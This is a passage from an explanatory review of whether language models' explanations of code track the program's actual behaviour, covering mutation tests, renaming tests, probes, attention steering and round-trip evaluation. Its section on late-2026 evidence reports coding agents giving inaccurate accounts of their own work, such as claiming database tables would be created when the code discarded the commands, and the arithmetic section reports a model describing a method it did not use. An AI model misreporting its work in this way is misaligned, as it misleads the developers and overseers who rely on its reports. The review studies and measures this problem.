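# Do language models' explanations of code reflect how they represent the program?

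## What would it mean for an explanation to reflect the model's representation of a program?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is computer code, along with the comments, manuals and forum answers that people write about code. The model can therefore write a fluent paragraph explaining what a function does, even if the function was not in its training text. Programmers use these explanations to understand unfamiliar software and to check code written by other people or models.

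An explanation can be true even if it doesn't come from a representation of what the program does, so its source has to be examined separately from its accuracy. Functions usually have names that fit them, and most loops resemble thousands of others, so a model could often describe a program correctly from its name and general appearance, without representing what happens when it runs. Such a model would be likely to go wrong on code that doesn't do what its name suggests. That code often contains a bug, which is when a reader most needs the explanation.

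### What a program does

A program's behaviour is what it outputs for each input, together with the states it passes through on the way. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, use the standard notion of a trace, which is the sequence of intermediate states, such as variable values, in one run of the program on one input. The meaning of a program is then the collection of all its traces. They note that this definition is appealing partly because novice programmers' ability to trace code correlates with their ability to explain it. This finding is about students and may not carry over to language models.

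Take a short function in the programming language Python:

```python
def largest(items):
    best = items[0]
    for item in items[1:]:
        if item < best:
            best = item
    return best
```

The function stores the first item of a list as `best`, goes through the remaining items, and replaces `best` whenever the next item is smaller. On the list [3, 1, 2] its trace looks like this:

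| Step | `item` | Is `item` smaller than `best`? | `best` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | no test | 3 |
| First pass | 1 | yes, 1 < 3 | 1 |
| Second pass | 2 | no, 2 > 1 | 1 |
| Return | | | 1 |

So `largest` returns 1, and on any non-empty list of numbers it returns the smallest. The name is a semantic cue, meaning text that suggests what code does without affecting how it runs, and here the cue is wrong. Replacing `<` with `>` would make the function return the largest number, and `best` would stay at 3 throughout. A small edit like this that changes what a program does is called a mutation. Renaming the function to `f` and the variable to `a` is a behaviour-preserving edit, since every trace goes through the same values as before.

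Two programs can also agree on every output but have different traces. Sorting the list and returning its first item gives the same answers as `largest` without keeping a running `best`. Both programs fit the description "returns the smallest item", but only the loop fits "keeps the smallest item found so far".

### From code to the next word

A language model receives code as a series of tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, or symbols. Models differ in how they split text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and text position is called an activation.

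Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already at that position, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The model therefore writes an explanation of `largest` one token at a time, and at some point the next token has to begin either "largest" or "smallest".

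Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so the activations at the function's name, in the first line, cannot hold any information about the `<` three lines below. Whatever the network computes about the bug must be at the `<` or after it. *What Do Language Models Model?* (Klein, 2025) gives a further constraint: the weights are fixed after training, so anything specific to the present input must be in the residual stream. If a model represents the fact that this particular `largest` returns the smallest item, it does so in its activations. But the activations also contain the misleading name, and even a bad explanation is produced from them. Whether an explanation reflects the model's representation of the program therefore depends on which information in the activations it uses.

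Researchers study this with two basic tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the current value of `best`, from a model's activations. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. In the example Lincroft and colleagues use, a model completes a sentence about the Colosseum's location with "Rome", and patching in activations from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris".

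### Three separate claims

When people say a model "understands" a piece of code because it explains the code well, they usually conflate three claims that need different evidence.

An explanation of a program is accurate if it is true of the code, which anyone can check by running the program, without examining the network. A second claim is that the model's activations represent the program's behaviour, which could be true even if the model never wrote an explanation. A third claim is that the explanation is grounded, meaning that the model produces it from its representation of this program's behaviour, so changing the representation would change the explanation.

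An explanation can be grounded in a model's representation of a program only if the model has such a representation. No other inference between the claims is safe. A model may explain a program accurately by relying entirely on a well-chosen name, or it may represent the program's behaviour well and still write its explanation from the comments. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) makes a related point about understanding in general, treating the attribution of understanding to a model as a claim about its internal organisation. The claim is a bet that anyone who reverse-engineered the mechanisms behind the model's performance would find grounds for trusting it. A good explanation may be a reason to make that bet, but it cannot establish that those grounds exist.

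Grounding is also the hardest of the three to test. Suppose a researcher runs a model on `largest` and on the corrected version with `>`, then patches activations from the corrected run into the faulty one, and the explanation switches from "smallest" to "largest". The patched activations clearly affect the explanation, but this may be only because they carry the symbol `>`, which the model then paraphrases. A stronger test would patch in activations from a program that finds the largest item with quite different code and has no `>` to copy.

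### When activations represent behaviour

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an intermediate activation, whatever it contains. Philosophers of cognitive science require more. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property when it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's conditions are similar to Harding's but don't include the possibility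 of error.

Information by itself is a weak requirement. Harding, like Jin and Rinard, measures it as mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), the amount by which knowing Y reduces the average uncertainty about X. The output of `largest` on [3, 1, 2] follows entirely from the text of the function and the list, so activations that held a perfect copy of that text would carry full information about the output, even if the network had never computed it. Jin and Rinard take seriously the possibility that a probe might find a purely syntactic record of the program and itself learn to interpret it. Harding's partial remedy is to favour simple probes, ideally linear ones, because they plausibly resemble how the rest of the network could read the information.

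Showing that a model uses the information in its activations requires a different kind of evidence. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which counts as a map for someone who navigates by it but not for someone who can only soak up spilled milk with it. Activations can likewise contain information that the model doesn't use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a probe may detect leftovers of earlier processing that later layers never use. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene on the activations and observe the effect on the output.

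Harding and Yetman disagree about how widely a system must use an encoding for it to count as a representation. Harding ties representation to a particular task. Yetman objects that this limits what a representation can explain, because a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city. Yetman's version may well be better as a general theory, but Harding's has an advantage for code explanations. A model might use its encoding of the value 1 when asked what `largest([3, 1, 2])` returns and ignore it when asked what the function does, so evidence that it uses the encoding in one of these tasks doesn't settle whether it does in the other.

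The representation must also follow what the code does rather than how it looks. Yetman's robustness condition suggests this. In the `largest` example, a representation of behaviour should stay the same when every variable is renamed and change when `<` becomes `>`. A state that tracks the function's name would do the reverse. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe two similar checks for an internal feature, which are whether it responds to its object under many descriptions and whether it responds most strongly to that object alone. For `largest`, the relevant state would be active for code that finds a minimum, however it is written, and inactive for code that finds a maximum.

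That second check is easy to neglect, because a state can capture part of a program's behaviour and miss the part that matters. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) studies the roles that variables play in programs. In `largest`, `best` is a "most-wanted holder", a variable that keeps the best candidate so far. Code for a minimum and code for a maximum can both use a variable in this role. One feature the paper examines in Google's Gemma 3 4B responds both to a loop that keeps a running minimum and to calls of `max`. A probe that found the role of `best` in a model's activations would detect something real about the program, but it would not show whether the function returns 1 or 3.

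Representing one run is also different from representing the whole program. Activations that encode 1 after the model has processed `largest([3, 1, 2])` represent the result of a single run, while "returns the smallest item" describes every run. Connecting the two requires showing that the encoding is correct across many lists, and that the model's general description depends on it.

### The possible cases

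With accuracy, representation and grounding kept apart, an explanation of `largest` can stand in several relations to what is inside the model.

| Case | What the model writes | What lies behind it | Accurate? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from a representation of behaviour | "Returns the smallest item" | Activations encode that the function returns the smallest item, and the sentence depends on them | Yes | Yes |
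| Recited or paraphrased | "Replaces `best` whenever an item is smaller, so it ends with the smallest" | A familiar pattern of loop, or the wording of the code itself | Yes | No |
| False despite the encoding | "Returns the largest item" | Activations encode 1 for [3, 1, 2], but the sentence follows the name | No | No |
| False with nothing encoded | "Returns the largest item" | Only the name and the general look of the code | No | No |

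The sentence "Returns the largest item" doesn't show whether the activations behind it encode the value 1. This matters in practice because a better way of reading the activations might recover the correct value if it is there, but no technique will help if it is absent. Experiments with mutated code identify false explanations without showing whether the activations encode the correct value. Successful probes show that something is encoded, but not that the explanation draws on it.

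Harding's condition about error allows a case that the table leaves out, in which an explanation is false but grounded. The activations might encode 3 as the output, and the model might write "Returns the largest item" because of that encoding. The explanation would be grounded because it reflects the model's representation of the program, and false because that representation is wrong.

Reciting a pattern and representing behaviour are harder to separate than the table suggests. The usual alternative to a representational account is a look-up table, which matches stored inputs with outputs and fails on anything new. Some critics of language models propose a looser version, in which the model sorts new inputs into buckets by their resemblance to old ones. Yetman replies that these buckets already represent whatever features the sorting relies on. That seems right, but it leaves open which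 features those are. A model that groups `largest` with other "loops containing `<` and an assignment" represents something about text. To check whether it represents anything more, one could rewrite the condition as `if not item >= best`, which doesn't change the behaviour on ordinary numbers.

### Explaining a program and explaining one's own reasoning

When a model writes "This function returns the smallest item", it is describing a program in the prompt. If it adds that it stepped through the loop with a short list, it is also describing its own reasoning. That second description is faithful when it matches the computation that produced the answer.

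An example from arithmetic suggests that a model can give a grounded explanation without faithfully reporting how it reached that explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The answer is correct, but the description of the method is false. By analogy, a model could describe `largest` correctly from a real representation of the function's behaviour, then falsely claim to have executed it line by line. It could also write "returns the largest item" and truthfully add that it relied on the function's name, which would be a faithful report of an ungrounded explanation.

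The arithmetic case does not show that explanations of code are equally detached from what the network computes. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people write, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such examples. To explain code, the model has to describe the program, and people have also written a vast number of descriptions of programs. No comparable body of text describes the network's inner workings, which the model would have to describe to explain how it does arithmetic.

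Good results on self-explanation do not transfer to explanations of code either. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finds that models fine-tuned to describe their own internal computations do so more accurately than other models trained to describe them, an advantage known as privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts this pattern but disputes its significance, arguing that a model already operates in its own representational space, while an outside model first has to align itself with that space. Either way, the advantage concerns information that is hard to get from outside the model. The text of `largest`, by contrast, is in the prompt, where any model can process it. The fine-tuning also taught the models a skill, so the results are little evidence of how an ordinary model comes to describe a function.

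*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes judging a self-report by whether it shares computational structure with the decision it reports, without relying on what the report says. This test may carry over to programs. It would compare the computation a model uses to predict that `largest([3, 1, 2])` returns 1 with the computation it uses to describe the function in words.

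## Do explanations describe what the code does or what it appears meant to do?

A function's intent is what its author apparently meant it to do, which a reader can guess from its name, its comments and familiar patterns in its code. In working code, intent and behaviour usually agree, so a correct explanation could describe either. Researchers distinguish the two by editing the program and asking the model to explain it again. An explanation based on behaviour should change after a mutation, a small edit that changes what the code does, but keep its content after an edit that preserves behaviour, even one that replaces every name in the program.

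Both tests need only the text the model writes. They can measure whether explanations are accurate and which features of the code the explanations depend on.

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) examined bugs in code generated by DeepSeek and Claude Opus models to see whether a reader could recognise the wrong behaviour from plain-language documentation, without inspecting Python-specific details. A reader could do so for 156 of 191 DeepSeek bugs and 169 of 203 Opus bugs. Typically, the program drops records that the user expected to keep, or silently returns a fallback value where the user expected an error. Documentation exposes such a bug only if it describes what the code does rather than what it was meant to do.

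### Changing the behaviour and keeping the look

Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of summaries in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They gave a model a program with the prompt "Explain the following code snippet in plain English." They then made one mutation to the program and repeated the prompt in a fresh session. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero, so chance should account for little of the difference between the two summaries.

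The mutations were of three types. A statement mutation removes, duplicates or moves a statement. A value mutation changes a constant or a parameter, and a decision mutation changes an arithmetic or logical operator. Changing `>` to `<` in the function `largest` would be a decision mutation.

A human annotator read the two summaries side by side, and the model passed if the annotator could tell what had changed in the code. Khatib and colleagues decided against automatic scores that count shared words, because two good descriptions of the same logic can have few words in common. They also rejected rebuilding the program from its summary, because errors in the rebuilding could hide a change as small as one operator.

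The study has 624 evaluations. Of these, 324 tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on 12 programs with 27 mutations each. The other 300 tested both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on 50 human-written programs with three mutations each.

One of the mutated functions is very short:

```python
# Original
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[0]

# Mutated
def get_min(self):
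    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[-1]
```

A heap keeps its smallest item at the front of a list, at index 0. In Python, index -1 means the last item, which can be any of the larger ones. On the heap [1, 3, 2], the original function uses index 0 and returns 1, while the mutated function uses index -1 and returns 2. GPT-4 summarised both as "This method returns the smallest element in the heap". In the mutated function, the name, the heap and the check for an empty list all fit that summary, and only the index contradicts it. Because the summary is correct for the original function, testing that function alone would not have shown that GPT-4's summary didn't depend on the index.

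In the first experiment, GPT-4 did much worse as the programs became more complex:

| Kind of program | Mutations that annotators could identify from GPT-4's summaries |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| Single class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes with multithreading (parts that run at the same time) | 17.3% |

Program length made a statistically significant difference, but the type of mutation and its place in the program did not. The median program was 60 lines long where GPT-4 passed and 116 where it failed. Part of the decline may therefore come from omission rather than misunderstanding, since anyone who explains a 116-line program in a few paragraphs has to leave out most of the lines, including many they understood.

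### Leaving a detail out and getting it wrong

The pass rates combine two kinds of failure, and only one of them makes the explanation false. Both occur in Khatib and colleagues' mutations of the `find` function in Kruskal's algorithm, which connects points at the lowest total weight. The function follows links from an item to its parent, then to that item's parent, and so on, until it reaches an item that is its own parent, which is the root of the group.

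One mutation changed the test `parent[i] == i` to `parent[i] != i`. GPT-4 still described the original behaviour. It wrote that the function calls itself when `i` is not its own parent, but the mutated function returns immediately in that case.

In another mutation, `return i` became a bare `return`, so `find` no longer returns a value. GPT-4 had not mentioned the return value in either summary, and the annotators couldn't see the change. Khatib and colleagues treat this as a missing detail. An explanation that omits the changed detail can still be true of both programs, and the model may have represented the change without mentioning it. An explanation that describes the original behaviour is false of the code in the prompt, so it is much better evidence that the model described what the code appeared meant to do.

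It can be hard to separate a description of what code does from a description of what it appears meant to do. GPT-4 also wrote that the function with the bare `return` "recursively finds the root", but the function always returns nothing, so its caller never gets the root. A strict reader might call this summary false as well. Statements about purpose often have this problem because they are true only if the details of the code achieve that purpose. Either way, GPT-4's 17.3% on multithreaded programs doesn't mean that the other 82.7% of its summaries contained false statements.

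The clearest false descriptions concern standard algorithms. The researchers deleted the line `j += 1` from a merge sort, and GPT-4 still described the increment. In a hash table, they changed size divided by capacity to size multiplied by capacity, and GPT-4 still wrote "divided". A third program printed each customer's wallet balance. The researchers changed it to print the contents of customers' shopping carts but left the label "Wallet: " in the code, and GPT-4 still reported wallet balances.

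These errors probably have different sources. The label is a removable semantic cue in the prompt. The mutated merge sort contains no text about the missing increment, so GPT-4 must have supplied it from its general knowledge of merge sorts. Cleaning up names and comments would not prevent that kind of error.

### The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

For the second and third experiments, Khatib and colleagues took 50 programs from Less Basic Python Problems, a collection that people wrote from scratch or from non-public sources to keep it out of training data.

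| Type of mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-4 scored 49.3%, well below the 76.5% it reached on single functions in the first experiment, although most of these programs are single functions too. The new problems were harder, and GPT-4 had drafted the earlier programs itself, which may have made them unusually easy for it to summarise.

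GPT-5.2 did far better on the same mutations. In more than 48% of the cases it passed, it used words such as "bug", "incorrect" or "will crash". Khatib and colleagues suspect that the model may have recognised departures from familiar patterns without reasoning deeply about the code. They also found many cases in which both models mentioned the changed line but then explained the function as if it still worked as intended. Such summaries pass the test but would mislead a reader who relied on their main message.

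The study was limited to a single prompt, and a programmer who asked specifically about bugs or edge cases might get better answers. Two authors classified the first 324 cases, agreeing on 96.6%, but only one classified the later 300. The same person judged both models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either percentage. GPT-5.2 was never tested on the multi-class and multithreaded programs on which GPT-4 did worst, so its 85.3% applies only to simple functions. The annotators also had two summaries to compare, while a programmer reading an unfamiliar function has only one.

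### Keeping the behaviour and changing the look

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) made the opposite edit, replacing the names in Python programs while keeping the structure and behaviour. They asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to summarise both versions. The programs were classes from ClassEval, which have descriptive names with a median length of about eight characters, and programming contest solutions from LiveCodeBench, where the median is about two. GPT-4o scored each summary from 1 to 5 against a reference summary, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

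| What the model summarised | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, whole classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, single methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

One of the ClassEval programs implements the game Minesweeper. When the code had names such as `MinesweeperGame`, `sweep` and `check_won`, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how it starts and how a player wins. After the renaming, it described the code line by line, including updates to a grid and additions to neighbouring cells, but never mentioned a game. Le and colleagues saw explanations of other ClassEval programs shift in the same way, from stating the program's purpose to describing its lines.

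The judge compared each summary with a reference that states the program's purpose, so a line-by-line narration loses points even if every sentence in it is true. A summary could correctly describe the program's behaviour, which is what happens to the grid, and still miss its intent, which is to implement Minesweeper. The drop in scores therefore shows that much of what the models wrote about purpose came from the names, but not that they described the renamed code falsely.

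Still, the narration isn't a good sign. A person who knows Minesweeper could probably recognise it without any names, from the way the counts in neighbouring cells work, but they would have to combine the lines into a picture of what the whole class does. Narrating line by line doesn't require that picture. GPT-4o may have had one and not used it, but the summaries give no evidence that it did.

Renaming barely changed the scores on LiveCodeBench. Le and colleagues infer that models rely on algorithmic structure when names carry little information. In one of their examples, a function compares each character in a string with its mirror image, uses Python's `min` to pick the alphabetically earlier one, and writes it in both places, so "ab" becomes "aa". With or without the original names, the model summarized the code as turning a string into a palindrome by changing characters symmetrically.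 This is true, but it would also be true if `max` replaced `min` and "ab" became "bb". The summary is stable under renaming partly because it leaves out the detail that a mutation would change, so a vague explanation can do well on a renaming test.

A study of algorithm recognition supports the same conclusion. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) asked models to identify implementations of known algorithms, then gave every identifier a random name. Recall, the share of real implementations that the models found, fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points, so models can recognise a standard algorithm from its structure alone. But a model can recognise an algorithm without following what a particular implementation does. GPT-4 presumably recognised the merge sort with the missing increment, yet it described the increment as if it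 were there.

### Names that point the wrong way

A misleading name contradicts the code, as `largest` does, whereas a meaningless name only removes information. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) created this contradiction by giving each of 600 functions the names from an unrelated function, without changing its structure or behaviour. For comparison, they also made versions with neutral names such as `func0` and `var0`.

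In their most informative test, they gave a model the code and two descriptions, one true of the function and one taken from the donor, and asked it to choose between them. The models all date from 2024.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
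| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

With neutral names, three of the four models chose about as well as with the original ones, so the rest of the code gave them enough evidence to choose correctly. (Some of that evidence was still verbal, since the researchers didn't change the names of external functions.) With the donor's names, the same models chose the donor's description between a fifth and just over a quarter of the time. A lack of ability doesn't easily explain these errors. The misleading names seem to have outweighed evidence that the models could use.

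Summaries that the models wrote freely also resembled the donor's description more than a random one, though they were still closer to the description of the real function. Replacing just the function's name did more damage than replacing just the name of a parameter or local variable, even though a function's name appears only about once in its own code.

These results on free summaries deserve less weight than those from the choice test. Shen and colleagues scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a human reference, in order. To check the measure, they shuffled all the tokens of the input, which destroys the program. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries scored 15.04 for the shuffled code, 14.97 for working code with neutral names and 18.75 for the original code. Because the shuffled code scored about the same as the working code with neutral names, ROUGE-L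 is weak evidence of whether a summary follows the code's behaviour.

The researchers warned the models that someone might have altered the names and told them to substitute neutral ones before answering. This improved several scores but did not close the gap for any model. Names had less influence when the question was the type of a variable and nearby code already determined the answer. In those cases, changing the variable's name shifted accuracy by at most about three points.

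*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) also found that misleading names hurt models' output predictions more than meaningless names do, at least for several of the small models tested.

A stronger model handled readable code much better. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a JavaScript program that simulates nodes pushing each other apart. He replaced names with plausible but wrong ones, such as changing `repulsion` to `attraction`. In readable code, Opus 4.6 overrode the wrong names in every test. He then ran the renamed program through an obfuscator, which makes code hard to read by scrambling its control flow and encoding its names, and asked the model to restore readable code.

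This time the model kept the wrong names in every baseline run. Yet in 15 of the 17 runs he scored for this, it also described the operation correctly, for instance labelling the constant `attraction` as the strength of the repulsion. Telling the model to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in any run. Asking it to write a fresh implementation reduced the wrong names to at most 20% of runs for this program and to none for a pathfinding program.

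This behaviour may not be a mistake, since someone who asks for the original code back may want the original names, including the bad ones. Either way, text that follows a misleading name doesn't prove that the model failed to work out what the code does, because here the same response also contained the right description. The evidence is thin, though, because a single author designed the programs, ran the tests and scored the comments knowing which names were wrong, and the tests on readable code were exploratory single runs.

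### From naming a formula to tracing the code

Obfuscation can also change the kind of explanation a model gives without changing its answer. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) asked a model to explain how it would predict the output of a Java program, and then to predict it. The program computes a binomial coefficient, in this case the number of ways to choose two items from three. When the method was named `binomialCoefficient`, the model identified the formula and correctly answered 3. The researchers then gave the method a meaningless name, added code with no effect and complicated the control flow. This time the model worked through the branches, followed the variable through the loop, and again answered 3.

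Both explanations led to the right output, but the one that follows the variable would be more useful if the loop contained a bug. It might reveal the bug, while a model can go from the method name to the formula without reading the loop.

Rong and colleagues built a method called CodeSteer to push models towards the second kind of explanation. It first analyses the program without running it and selects R⁺(I) ∩ R⁻(O), the parts that the inputs can influence and that can influence the outputs. It also selects the conditions that control those parts. In `largest`, these would include the comparison `item < best`.

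CodeSteer then intervenes while the model is writing. Each position k in the text has an attention weight A(k), which sets how much information the model takes from that position. The method gives each position a relevance score p(k) and replaces the weight with one proportional to

A(k) · (p(k) + ε)^β

where β sets the strength of the steering and ε is a small constant that prevents any factor from reaching zero. The weights then have to add up to one again, so relevant positions gain attention at the expense of others. The intervention affects only some of the attention components in the later layers, and it leaves the trained network unchanged.

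To see what this did to the explanations, the researchers examined reasoning that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, wrote about renamed programs. They used only cases that the model answered correctly in all three conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the explanations, and people checked the labels.

| The explanation… | Original code | Renamed code | Renamed code with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
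| refers to particular statements in the code | 86.5% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| follows the execution step by step | 74.2% | 71.3% | 87.3% |
| relies on a name or other surface cue | 6.3% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| contains an unsupported or invented step | 28.7% | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| gives an answer with no reasoning | 16.1% | 2.7% | 1.3% |

Renaming made the model refer to the code more often, but also rely on surface cues slightly more often. Steering reduced that reliance and produced more step-by-step explanations, but it did not reduce invented steps, which appeared in about a quarter of the explanations in every condition. All of these explanations accompanied correct answers, so a detailed explanation of the code does not guarantee that the answer came from the steps described.

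Steering is also a limited test of grounding. It changes what the model attends to, but a model has to attend to `<` both to work out its effect and to translate the symbol into English. These explanations also describe one run of a program on a known input, which is easier than describing what the program does in general.

### Evidence from the models of late 2026

No mutation test of summaries appears to have been published for models newer than GPT-5.2. The closest evidence concerns coding agents, which are models that edit and run software over many steps and then report what they did. Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 such reports from real conversations with developers in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). They found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. They call these claims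 unfaithful, but they compared them with code and logs, not with the model's internal computation, so their result is evidence about the reports' accuracy.

Some of the errors look like descriptions of intent. One agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create missing database tables, and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The routine actually discarded every command it received, because each one began with a comment. Another agent reported a list with "infinite scroll" when the code had a "Load more" button. A third reported that a function filters out certain sessions before displaying the rest. The function did contain that filter, but under one condition the code returned early and disabled it.

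The 37% figure shouldn't be applied to explanations of code that a user supplies. An agent has just attempted a task, so it starts with a much stronger expectation of what the code should do. The figure also includes miscounted files and misreported test results.

Yang and colleagues gave a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, the reports and the records of the work, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It flagged 59.71% of those that the annotators had marked. They then built a detector on the same model, with instructions to extract each claim, compare it with the records and watch for known types of error. The detector flagged 86.98%. The plain request seems to have drawn out only part of what the model could do. The same may be true of the prompt "Explain the following code snippet in plain English". If so, the mutation results understate how well a model can describe behaviour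 when asked more precisely.

### Passing the test by copying the edit

A more basic problem with mutation tests is that a model can pass without working out what the mutation does, and better prompts would not fix this. Khatib and colleagues report one success with a merge sort, which splits a list in two, sorts each half and merges the results. The original code splits any list with more than one item. The mutation changed `len(arr) > 1` to `len(arr) > 2`, and GPT-4 wrote that the function first checks whether the length is greater than 2. The summary passed because it clearly showed the change.

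As a result, the function no longer sorts lists of two items. If the rest of the code is a standard merge sort, it turns [4, 3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 4, 3]. GPT-4 could have written its sentence just by translating `> 2` into English, without working out this effect.

Calling the change a bug doesn't prove understanding either. In another mutation of the same function, the code divided the length by 3 instead of 2. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake and gave the correct number. In a standard merge sort, this mistake crashes the program. A list of two items splits into an empty list and the same two items, so the function keeps calling itself on those two items until Python stops it with an error. A model can identify the wrong number by comparing the code with merge sorts in its training data, without working out that the program crashes.

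Failures on mutated code are more informative than passes. If the model describes the mutated code falsely, that shows its explanation did not follow this program's behaviour. A pass shows that the explanation depends on the edited text, as it would even if the model translated the program one line at a time.

Some mutations make it harder for a model to explain the code correctly by copying from it. Suppose someone changes the first line of `largest` from `best = items[0]` to `best = 0` and renames the function `f`. The loop still replaces `best` only when it finds a smaller number, so the function now returns 0 for every list of positive numbers. A model could copy the edit by writing that `best` starts at 0. To write that the function returns 0 for such lists, it would have to combine the starting value with the comparison two lines below, because neither the name nor any single line contains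 that answer.

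## Can the program be rebuilt from the explanation?

The round-trip test measures whether a description of a program is enough to rebuild working code. One model describes the program in words, a second model writes new code from the description alone, and the researcher runs both programs to check whether they behave alike. A line-by-line description could pass without saying what the program is for. Nobody has to write a reference summary or judge the wording.

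The test measures whether an explanation is accurate. It also measures whether the explanation is complete, because the second model can't reliably rebuild a condition that the text leaves out.

### One round trip, step by step

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, gave the test its usual name and formula. They call the model that writes the description the forward model, and the one that writes code from it the backward model. In their experiments a single model did both jobs with different prompts. They borrowed the idea from software testing, where programmers check that compressing some data and then decompressing it gives the data back. (*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tests models on carrying out such algorithms in both directions.)

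The forward model sees a file with one stretch of code highlighted, and describes that stretch in at most 128 characters. The researchers delete the code, put the description in its place as a "TODO" comment, and ask the backward model to implement it. Then they run unit tests, which are small programs that check the code's results on chosen inputs. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so passing the tests stands in for equivalence. The score is

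RTC(x) ≈ (1 / (N_f · N_b)) · Σ_y Σ_x̂ sim(x̂, x)

Here x is the original code, y is a description of it, and x̂ is a program written from y. The similarity sim(x̂, x) is 1 if the new program passes every test and 0 otherwise. N_f is the number of descriptions, and N_b is the number of programs written from each description. Allamanis and colleagues used three descriptions and one program per description, so a piece of code can score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

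One example scored 1/3. The code fragment comes from a function that skips items it has seen recently. The function keeps the last few items in a "window", with a count for each, and when the window is full it lowers the count of the oldest item. Google's Gemini Pro described the fragment three times. The first description explained how the count goes down but left out that this happens only when the window is full. The code rebuilt from it therefore crashes on the first pass, when it tries to take an item out of an empty window. The second description included the condition, and its code passed, but the third description was wrong.

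The first description fails by omission, as some summaries did in the mutation tests, but here the crash shows that the missing detail matters.

*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used this test slightly before it had a name. It asked models to explain the solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and then to regenerate the code from their own explanations. GPT-4 succeeded on 64.6% of the Python problems, compared with 86.6% when it worked from the human-written descriptions that come with HumanEval. Part of this gap is unrelated to understanding, because the human descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which the models were not asked to provide.

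### How much the description adds

The code around the gap often gives the answer away. A backward model that sees the line `def is_palindrome(string: str) -> bool:` can probably write the function without any description. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeat the second half of the trip with the comment "TODO: Implement." in place of the description, and subtract the result. They call the difference the forward lift:

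L(x) = RTC(x) − E[sim(x̂₀, x)]

where x̂₀ is code written from the uninformative comment, and E is the average over such attempts. On HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct scored 40.2% with a lift of 30.4 points. Without the description it had therefore solved 40.2 − 30.4 = 9.8% of the problems. The same subtraction works for the other models:

| Model | Score with its own description | Forward lift | Score without the description |
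|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct | 40.2% | 30.4 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 34.8% | 19.6 | 15.2% |
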